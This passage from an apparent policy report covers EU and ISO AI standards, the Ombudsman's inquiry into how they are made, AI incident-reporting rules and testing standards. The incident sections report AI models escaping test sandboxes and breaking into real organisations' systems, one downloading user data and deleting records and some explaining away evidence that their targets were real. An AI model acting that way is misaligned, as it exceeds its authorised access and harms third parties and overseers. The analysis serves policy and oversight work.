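| Who can use it | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers, mainly of high-risk systems |
| Purpose | Responsible management of AI in line with the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty, good or bad | Probability and severity of harm |
| What the organisation may leave out | Any reference control, with a justification | No applicable requirement of the Act, though it can choose the method |
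| Monitoring after sale | General monitoring and correction | Separate clauses on monitoring and on serious incidents |
| Legal effect in the EU | None | Presumption of conformity with Article 17, since October 2026 |

The first row matters for the benefits office in the previous section. The office could use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage software it bought, while EN 18286 would apply to the supplier. If the office built the software itself, it would become a provider and need its own quality management system.

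CEN's draft European standard is weaker on consultation than IEEE 7000, which makes consultation obligatory. The draft puts the procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights in an "informative" annex, which contains no requirements. Elsewhere it lists consultation only among the things that checking a system "can" include, so our recruitment company could probably claim conformity without consulting any job applicants.

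### From the 2023 request to the October 2025 measures

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the drafters started from a legal text that legislators were still changing. In 2025 the Commission issued a revised request to match the final Act. The request still covers the ten subjects listed in The European Files, a policy magazine.

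In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission says the request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. It omits Article 9, on risk management, apparently by mistake, since it names the risk management standard in the same reply as one of the main documents under the request.

The standards were due by August 2025. That February, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its research centre reviewed all the drafts. According to the Commission, they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Such basic problems six months before the deadline made a delay very likely.

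Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist who chairs the AIQI Consortium, said the delay arose because the standards bodies had limited resources, JTC 21 had to find agreement among an unusually large and varied group, and the Commission was asking for standards on matters for which nobody had an established method. He pointed out that late standards are common in EU product law. Manufacturers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside cybersecurity assessments until the EU harmonised the relevant standards in 2025, and the revision of a cement standard has taken more than a decade. These precedents make JTC 21 look less incompetent, but they also suggest that the original timetable was unrealistic.

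In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, intended to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the draft would be published without a formal vote.

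The second change affects people outside the committee most. JTC 21 now deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it starts work on after publishing the current one. If a disability organisation pointed out during the enquiry that a test method ignores screen readers, and the draft passed anyway, the standard would be published with the fault. If the Commission then cited it, companies could legally rely on the faulty method while the committee worked on the correction. The Commission could prevent this by refusing to cite the standard, but then the shortcut would have saved little time.

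The measures came amid what Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, calls "heated debates" among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He sees a tension between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards that have broad support. The move to a small drafting group is central to these debates, because experts who had been writing a text together would now comment on one written by others. An organisation with one part-time expert may find commenting easier than drafting, but it will have less influence on the document's structure, which is hard to change late.

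CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary and that they consulted "institutional partners" and the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. The working groups still see each draft, and the enquiry remains open to everyone. CEN and CENELEC had a reasonable case for acting, because a standard that arrives after the law applies is of little use to the companies that need it. But publishing known faults to save time is a serious drawback, and the boards could have kept the right to a short revision for serious objections.

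### Publication and citation

EN 18286 was further along than the six late drafts and went to enquiry in the autumn of 2025. An online catalogue entry for the standard lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so the members may have voted on it despite the shortcut. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. After the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal, the standard's citation took effect on 14 October, almost three years and five months after the original request.

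The legal effect of EN 18286 is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it announces the publication with the sentence "This standard changes everything." CEN and CENELEC link the standard to Article 17, so the presumption of conformity covers a provider's quality management system. It does not extend to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight. The recruitment company could have an exemplary management system and still have to prove separately that its ranking was accurate.

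### How the late standards moved the law

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and public benefits, and from August 2027 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulated, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) on 8 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Regulation postpones the high-risk requirements and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of them would have applied.

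The legislators cited the late standards, which are voluntary, as one reason for delaying the binding law. They wrote in the Regulation's second recital that the missing standards, together with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements, had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Delaying the requirements was a political choice. According to CEN's own draft, legislators write such requirements so that assessors can apply them even without harmonised standards. Companies could have gathered their own evidence, at greater cost and with less certainty. Legislators chose to spare them this, so job applicants and benefit claimants will wait longer for the protections. The delay also reduced the value of the investment made by companies that had already prepared for August 2026.

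### The other requested standards

EN 18286 was the first standard that CEN and CENELEC published in support of the Act. In the announcement, they said the wider set would later cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The target for the late drafts was the last quarter of 2026. EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption. At the same speed, a standard published at the end of December 2026 would gain legal effect in spring 2027.

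The risk management standard, prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a European draft), matters most for EN 18286. CEN's enquiry draft of EN 18286 takes seven definitions from prEN 18228, including those of harm, risk, severity and fundamental rights, but prEN 18228 was still a working draft in October 2025. If the committee changes these definitions while finishing prEN 18228 and doesn't also revise EN 18286, the two standards could define risk differently. A company that builds its management system now accepts that possibility, although the changes would probably be small.

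If the remaining standards are late or inadequate, the Commission could write common specifications instead. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It also said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not satisfy the Act. Guidance is quicker to produce, but following it does not bring the presumption of conformity.

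### Ethical judgements in a technical committee

Some of the choices in these documents are ethical. Under CEN's draft, the severity of a risk to fundamental rights depends on the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether anyone can repair it, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. The drafters chose these factors but gave them no weights, so the recruitment company still has to decide whether a small disadvantage for 10,000 applicants is worse than a large one for ten. Putting consultation in an informative annex was also an ethical choice, although it looks like a matter of layout.

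The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, likewise wrote in her letter opening an inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems, as well as technical ones. In JTC 21, appointed experts draft the provisions on these choices, whereas UNESCO's member states voted on the values in its Recommendation.

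### Who are the members?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify these experts. It counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. Its researcher Bram Vranken called the delegation of public policymaking to a private body "deeply problematic", according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an unsigned article that repeats remarks from Euronews.

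The same article reports that the Observatory asked for lists of participants and got no answer. It had to identify members and their employers by other means, so its count covers only those it could find. Smith mentions hundreds of experts, so 143 may be well short of the total, and the missing members could shift the percentages in either direction.

The Commission cites a different result, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to the experts in March 2025. According to the answers, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission's summary gives no response rate, and the results are on an internal platform that requires a login.

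The two findings may both be true, although they appear to conflict. In the Observatory's count, about 64 of the 143 members did not work for companies or consultancies, eight short of the 72 needed for a majority. If eight of the people it classed as consultants had called themselves independent in the questionnaire, both findings would hold. A self-employed consultant might well do so, even with large technology companies as clients. Whether the findings conflict therefore depends on who is in the "independents" category, which an outsider cannot check.

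Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because someone whose employer pays for two days of drafting a week has more influence in a working group than someone who attends one meeting a month. There is some evidence that big technology companies do not run JTC 21. The convenor of the working group that drafted EN 18286 came from Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized firms. The consumer organisation ANEC had experts in every working group, but the environmental coalition ECOS mostly followed the work from a distance.

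The EU funds some of this participation. Its grants average €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), and Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million. This money has to cover standards work on everything from toys to construction products, not only AI.

### The complaint and the Commission's defence

The Observatory first put its criticism to the Commission in December 2024. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called transparency a key principle of standardisation and wrote that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In May 2025 the Observatory requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of the working group on quality management. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, and in late August the Commission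 answered that it did not hold the documents.

The complaint asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. It called for the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, for the consultants to disclose their clients, and for minutes and working documents to be public. The Observatory also wanted a better balance of interests in the committee.

The Observatory argued that if harmonised standards are law, people should be able to see how they are made. It based this argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of the bodies that write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that the public interest in free access to the law justified disclosing the harmonised standards at issue.

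The Ombudsman opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions, and the Commission answered on 12 February 2026. The Commission now accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act. The Commission often uses outside consultants to review standards for other laws, but it had decided to use its own staff for AI. It would check that each standard served the Act, though it could not dictate the technical content. Parliament and member states could still formally object after a standard was cited.

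The Commission defended the secrecy by arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. It also argued that disclosing preparatory texts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. The only affiliation the internal platform shows for each expert is the national body that appointed them. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct forbids them from revealing who said what, or whom the speakers work for, without prior consent.

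The Commission also defended the role of industry. Writing a technical specification requires people who know the technology, and companies are the main users of the finished specification. The rules for expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying those rules to JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

CEN and CENELEC claim the widest participation of stakeholders in European AI standardisation so far. They cite the inclusiveness task group, which dates from January 2023, and its newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. However, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) tells readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

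### The outcome, and how strong the criticism is

The Ombudsman did not consider the February reply sufficient. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for clarifying its supervision but wrote that important issues remained, especially transparency. She noted that the Court had never decided whether the public interest also required disclosure of minutes and lists of participants. Her team then arranged to meet Commission officials to discuss which legal instruments the Commission could use to demand more openness.

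The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she also encouraged the Commission to press for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions, which she cannot force it to follow. Her office announced the decision two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

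The criticism is strongest on affiliations. The Commission's point about conflicts of interest is a good reason not to exclude industry experts, but it does not justify hiding who employs them. The commercial argument does not justify it either, since publishing a list of drafters would not reduce sales of EN 18286. The experts' privacy deserves more weight, particularly for volunteers who criticise powerful companies. Publishing the number of experts from each employer, without names, would solve most of that problem.

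The case for releasing working drafts is weaker. Drafts contain copyrighted material that the standards bodies sell, and experts may speak more freely if their half-formed ideas will not appear in the press. The Commission can fairly reply that everyone can comment at the enquiry, but the October 2025 measures weaken that reply. If JTC 21 leaves the comments for the next edition, people outside the committee learn what is in the standard too late to change the first version to have legal effect.

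The evidence on industry dominance is inconclusive. Even a clear corporate majority on the committee would not prove that companies had weakened the text, and a balanced committee could also produce a weak one. A better test would be to compare successive drafts and trace who asked for each change, such as putting consultation in an informative annex, but the confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from doing this.

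### Mandate, completion, measurement and overlap

EN 18286 has a clear mandate because the Act requires quality management and the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standard by name. SC 42's mandate for ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the countries that voted for the project.

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are both finished, and the Commission has cited EN 18286. To follow the compliance strategy in EN 18286, a provider needs evidence about accuracy, human oversight and the Act's other technical requirements. The harmonised standards for producing that evidence were still unfinished when EN 18286 appeared.

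Two auditors should usually agree on whether a company has a compliance strategy, a procedure for serious incidents and records of its tests, but they could easily disagree on whether the tests were good enough. The Commission uses a checklist to review harmonised standards. Under its criteria, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, others should be able to reproduce the tests, and requirements should apply to the product rather than to the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 cannot fully meet the last criterion because Article 17 itself requires companies to manage resources. This is reasonable for a management system standard, as long as other documents supply the product tests.

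ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 overlap considerably but do not seem to conflict. An annex to CEN's draft matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and a provider can build on its existing management system instead of running a second one. Our recruitment company would mainly have to review its risk register again, separate harm to people from harm to the business, and add the legal requirements that its certification did not cover. This will be expensive for a small firm, but a single international standard could have avoided the extra work only if SC 42's members had agreed to write EU law into it.

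## Incident reporting: from the OECD framework to ISO/IEC 25870

Incident reporting deals with harm that impact assessment and quality management do not prevent. Someone records what went wrong and tells an authority or the public, so that other developers can avoid the same failure. The main attempt to standardise AI incident reports began at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD published a reporting framework in early 2025 and then asked SC 42 to turn it into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870.

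### The OECD's definitions and 29 criteria

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm includes harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of people's legally protected rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. It would be an incident if a fault in the benefits office's software stopped a family's payments and they lost their home, and a hazard if a tester found the fault before launch.

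The OECD team collected 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including a portal of product recalls and a database of AI incidents. It kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 to cover details they missed. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and the type of harm. The options for the connection include direct cause, failure to act and human error. Severity has five grades, from "hazard" to "disaster".

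The optional criteria include the date, the country, the system's name and the company behind it. This makes some sense, since the OECD wants anyone to be able to report, and a benefit claimant may not know who made the software. But if people answer only the mandatory questions, an analyst may not be able to tell whether two reports describe the same event, or whether one product keeps failing. The OECD allows anyone who sets up a reporting system to make more criteria mandatory, and a regulator dealing with companies probably should.

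### The ISO/IEC project

The OECD presented its framework at SC 42's plenary in spring 2025, and SC 42 had added the project to its work programme by July. *Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, the proposal that the British standards body BSI posted for comment, explains that the work was urgent because governments were starting to make reporting compulsory, and agreeing on one format early would be easier than aligning many national formats later. The proposal also had unusually broad political support for a technical document, since 44 countries had approved the OECD framework by consensus.

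In May 2026, the project's editor, Michael Garris, told a workshop at NIST, the US government's standards institute, that the working draft of ISO/IEC 25870 had 36 data elements (*Role of ISO/IEC 25870*). They cover the administration of the report, the incident, the AI system, the analysis, and other information. The drafters want to stay compatible with the OECD's 29 criteria. They have also compared their list with reporting schemes for medical devices, consumer products and cybersecurity, and with the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models.

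ISO's catalogue page for *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* still listed the project as a working draft in June 2026. The target date for publication is 19 October 2027. If the draft needs a final vote, the remaining comment and voting periods add up to at least 26 weeks, so a committee draft would have to go out by late April 2027, and well before then to leave time for revisions between stages.

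The working draft defines an AI incident more broadly than the OECD does, as an event that "results or can result in harm", which includes near misses according to a note. The fault that the tester found before launch would therefore be a hazard under the OECD's definition but an incident under the draft's. If the draft also keeps the OECD's severity grades, someone could correctly report an "incident" whose severity is "hazard". That is confusing, but the broader definition is better for learning from mistakes, because a near miss can reveal the same fault as an accident without anyone getting hurt.

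### Who reports, to whom, and when

The draft counts near misses as incidents but does not require anyone to report them. Garris lists what the standard will not cover: who is responsible for reporting, who should receive the report, which incidents meet the threshold, who should run a reporting system, and how to design one. The standard also won't set deadlines, because its scope is limited to data elements.

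*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. A standard list of data elements would have improved these messages, but it would not have got them to the right people sooner.

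SC 42 has good reason to leave these matters out, because its members can't create legal duties and countries have different regulators. The format is also useful to people who have no duty to report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, which a shared format would make easier.

However, identical forms do not make statistics comparable. Suppose two countries of the same size adopt ISO/IEC 25870. One requires companies to report near misses and receives 500 reports a year, while the other requires them to report only deaths and serious injuries and receives 12. Nobody could tell from these figures which country had the safer AI.

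In May 2026, IEEE, ISO and IEC jointly published *Software and systems engineering — Incident management*. It sets out how to log, investigate, classify and resolve incidents in any software. A company could use it to track a faulty model, but it is not mainly a guide to informing regulators. SC 42's logging standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, should help companies keep the evidence that a good report needs. According to NIST's *AI Incident Management*, the institute plans to update its guidance on cyberattacks against AI and to write recommendations on responding to misuse and malfunctions.

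UNESCO and ITU do not appear to have their own format for reporting AI incidents. ITU's standard X.1541 covers the exchange of computer security incident reports, but it is not specific to AI. UNESCO's tools assess systems and countries. In their acknowledgements, Perset and colleagues name experts from IEEE and CEN-CENELEC but nobody from UNESCO or ITU. UNESCO and ITU are liaisons of SC 42, so they could still nominate experts to work on ISO/IEC 25870.

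### Legal duties to report

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed their own laws.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
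| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Providers of such models that have signed the code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
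| California | Developers of frontier models | The state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois, from the start of 2027 | Developers of frontier models | State authorities | 72 hours |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so near misses do not count. The OECD's categories are similar but set no minimum level of harm to health or property.

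Under Article 73, the deadline depends on when the provider becomes aware of the incident and when it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

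Article 55 already applies to models that the Act considers capable of causing systemic risk, roughly the most powerful ones, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Commission has published a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that submitting a report does not mean admitting wrongdoing. This should make companies a little less reluctant to report borderline cases.

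Lawyers disagree about which incidents must be reported under the EU AI Act. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider this incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think it arguably fell outside the definition of a serious incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. The Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI sent no formal report on a later case, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

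The American threshold is higher. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that all three state laws define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the model deceived anyone, although reporting is meant to get such information to the authorities.

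They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or expose security failures. This would bring in many more reports, some of them trivial, and a company might test less thoroughly if it had to report every unexpected event. Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the burden with periodic reports for less urgent events, confidentiality, and a short first notice while engineers are still dealing with the problem. The remaining burden seems reasonable for the sake of learning about serious faults before they injure anyone.

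### The Anthropic test incidents

A real case illustrates how the OECD's criteria and the legal definitions work. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In these evaluations, a model has to break into a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they entered the systems of three real organisations.

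Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified its testing partner and began contacting the organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. In a September follow-up, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

A report on the whole series might look like this, with an asterisk for the mandatory criteria:

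| OECD criterion | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Title* | AI models enter real systems during security tests |
| Description* | Models with unintended internet access broke into outside organisations' systems |
| Connection to the AI system* | Human error; direct cause |
| Person reporting* | Employee of the developer |
| Supporting material* | Anthropic's two accounts and a published transcript |
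| Severity* | Incident or serious incident |
| Type of harm* | Economic or property; possibly fundamental rights |
| First known occurrence | January 2026 |
| Systems | Early version of Opus 4.6; Opus 4.7; Mythos 5; an internal research model |
| Affected groups | Businesses; possibly their users |
| Breadth of deployment | Other: tests before release |
| Autonomy | High |
| Action taken | Stopped the tests, informed those affected, tightened monitoring |

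The reported connection between the incidents and the AI system would have changed within six weeks. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend, so "human error" would have been the natural choice. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, which points to "direct cause" as well. A reporting system therefore needs a way to update earlier answers, or its statistics will reflect only the company's initial assessment.

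The number of incidents is also unclear. The OECD's definition allows a series of events to count as one incident, so these cases could produce one report or four. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, treats the first three as one. Fixed answer options make reports easier to compare only if the right ones are chosen, and this entry gives the models' task as "event/anomaly detection", which is a poor description of breaking into computers.

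The OECD's criteria also leave out when the developer discovered the incident and when it told the people affected, though they include when the incident first occurred. In the January case, Anthropic took about seven months to find out. That delay may be the most useful fact for a regulator who wants to know whether the company was monitoring its tests properly, but at present it would have to go in the free-text description.

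### Would any of the duties apply?

Article 73 would not require a report, because these were tests of general-purpose models and the high-risk rules are not yet in effect. California's law probably would not either. Nobody was injured, and the deception category is hard to apply because Anthropic says the models never tried to conceal evidence of what they did. The laws in New York and Illinois were not yet in force.

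Article 55 is the reporting duty most likely to apply. According to Anthropic's September account, one model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If the data concerned people in the EU, this could be a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which include data protection. The category for serious cybersecurity breaches in the code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, fits the case even better. If that category applies, the five-day reporting period that began on 24 July ended on 29 July, the day before Anthropic made the incident public. Anthropic's July account mentions no report to a regulator, though the company may have made one separately.

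Commentators also disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. The Commission's guidelines support this broader view, since they treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run. The broader view also fits the law's purpose better, because developers often test their most capable models before release and with fewer safeguards. No court has decided the question yet.

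According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and requested more information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. A complete incident report would have included most of this information from the start.

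### How aviation does it

In civil aviation, the data format, the duty to report and the investigation belong to one system. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, defines accidents and serious incidents and maintains a common format for data about them. Serious incidents include those with a high probability of an accident, such as a near-collision between two airliners, even if nobody on board notices. In the EU, pilots, controllers and engineers must report specified events within 72 hours, and their employers then have another 72 hours to inform the authority. Independent state investigators examine accidents and serious incidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame.

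AI has parts of such a system, but they are not connected. After the Anthropic incidents, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate. Anthropic gave it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. This was more access than the law clearly required, but it depends on an agreement with the company under investigation. An air accident investigator, by contrast, can seize the flight recorder.

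The comparison with aviation has limits, because aviation has had decades to agree on what an accident is, and a crash is hard to miss. An AI system can treat thousands of people unfairly without any of them knowing, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. Because AI regulators can't rely on victims to report incidents, a duty to search their own records is more important for AI developers than for airlines.

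### Applying the four questions

SC 42 has a clear mandate to set the reporting format, because the OECD asked for it and the member countries approved the project. Deciding who must report is properly a matter for legislators, and no standards body has a mandate to do it. SC 42 could still define graded thresholds for them to choose from, as it could for impact assessment.

The OECD framework and the EU code of practice are finished, but ISO/IEC 25870 is not. It will be published after several of the legal duties it could support take effect, so regulators are already designing forms without it. For example, the Commission consulted on a draft template for Article 73 in autumn 2025, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports.

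An assessor can easily check whether a report contains the mandatory information, but severity is harder to check, as the choice between "incident" and "serious incident" in the Anthropic case shows. Neither the OECD's criteria nor the Act gives a figure for when harm to property becomes serious.

The definitions overlap but do not match. The same intrusion can be an incident under the ISO/IEC draft, arguably a serious incident in the EU, and not reportable in California. A company can comply with all the rules by reporting to each authority that requires it, so the differences mainly create extra work and make statistics unreliable. Adding a data element to ISO/IEC 25870 for the legal duty, if any, that led to the report could partly fix the statistics by letting analysts compare reports made on the same basis.

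## Evaluation methods: what the testing standards cover

Developers test AI systems to find failures before they cause incidents. In an evaluation, a tester gives a system a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the results. An impact assessment or a management system may show that a company tested its product, but the quality of that evidence depends on the test. SC 42, ITU and IEEE have all worked on test methods.

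Suppose a health insurer offers its members a chatbot for medical questions. When someone describes the signs of a heart attack, the chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance, and the insurer wants to know how often it fails to.

### What a testing standard would have to fix

Two laboratories testing this chatbot need to agree on the property they are measuring to get comparable results. "Gives safe advice" is too vague, while "tells the user to call an ambulance in its first reply" is easy to check. However, a chatbot that sensibly asked one question first would fail the second test.

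Laboratories need to use similar test material. One that copies symptoms from a textbook will probably get better results than one that uses misspelled messages from frightened people. The number of runs matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The laboratories also have to report the same things, including any runs they threw away. Finally, someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable.

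A testing standard can set a method, a metric or a threshold. The method is the procedure the tester follows, the metric is the quantity the tester calculates, and the threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail.

### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

SC 42 writes its series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, together with SC 7, the ISO/IEC committee on software engineering. The series adapts an older set of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI.

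ISO/IEC published its overview, *Testing of AI — Part 2*, as a Technical Specification in November 2025. Under it, testers first identify the system's risks and then choose tests to match. The final draft describes tests for data quality and for models, techniques for designing test cases, and measures of coverage (how thoroughly the tests exercise the system). Planning tests around risks is sound, but the result depends on which risks the team lists. For example, a team worried mainly about rude replies might never test whether the system misses heart attacks.

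ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 3* gives guidance on verification, which checks that a system matches its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. ISO/IEC sent the first final draft back to the committee in October 2025, and a second final draft reached the approval stage in February 2026.

ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 7* will cover red teaming for all types of AI system, from choosing objectives and lines of attack to reporting the findings. SC 42 registered the project in April 2025, and ISO/IEC still listed it at that early stage in August 2026.

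Part 8 is the most relevant to our chatbot, because it covers systems that take a written prompt and generate text. Singapore proposed it to make test results easier to reproduce and compare, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. The proposal for ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 8* calls current testing methods fragmented and reports that model developers increasingly want a standard. Part 8 combines red teaming with benchmarking, in which the tester scores a system against criteria set in advance.

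The proposal also limits the red teaming in Part 8 to attacks through prompts, which excludes data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs). The drafters plan to describe what a good assessment should achieve, without giving quantitative details such as a "minimum number of prompts". By June 2026, ISO/IEC had a working group draft.

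Other parts are further off. SC 42's 2025 business plan lists an introduction to the series and a part on machine learning systems that stop learning before release under its 36-month horizon. It lists a part on testing systems that continue to learn in use under "5 years+", which means 2030 or later. The plan numbers this last part 42119-8, which is already the number of the project on generated text. The committee will presumably renumber one of them, but for now readers may need the title to tell which one an SC 42 document means by "42119-8".

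### Performance and language processing

ISO/IEC 4213 covers how to measure performance. The current edition, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), is a Technical Specification that covers only classification, or sorting cases into categories. Its replacement, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, will be a full International Standard. It adds regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar cases) and recommendation. SC 42 registered the draft for enquiry on 29 May 2026.

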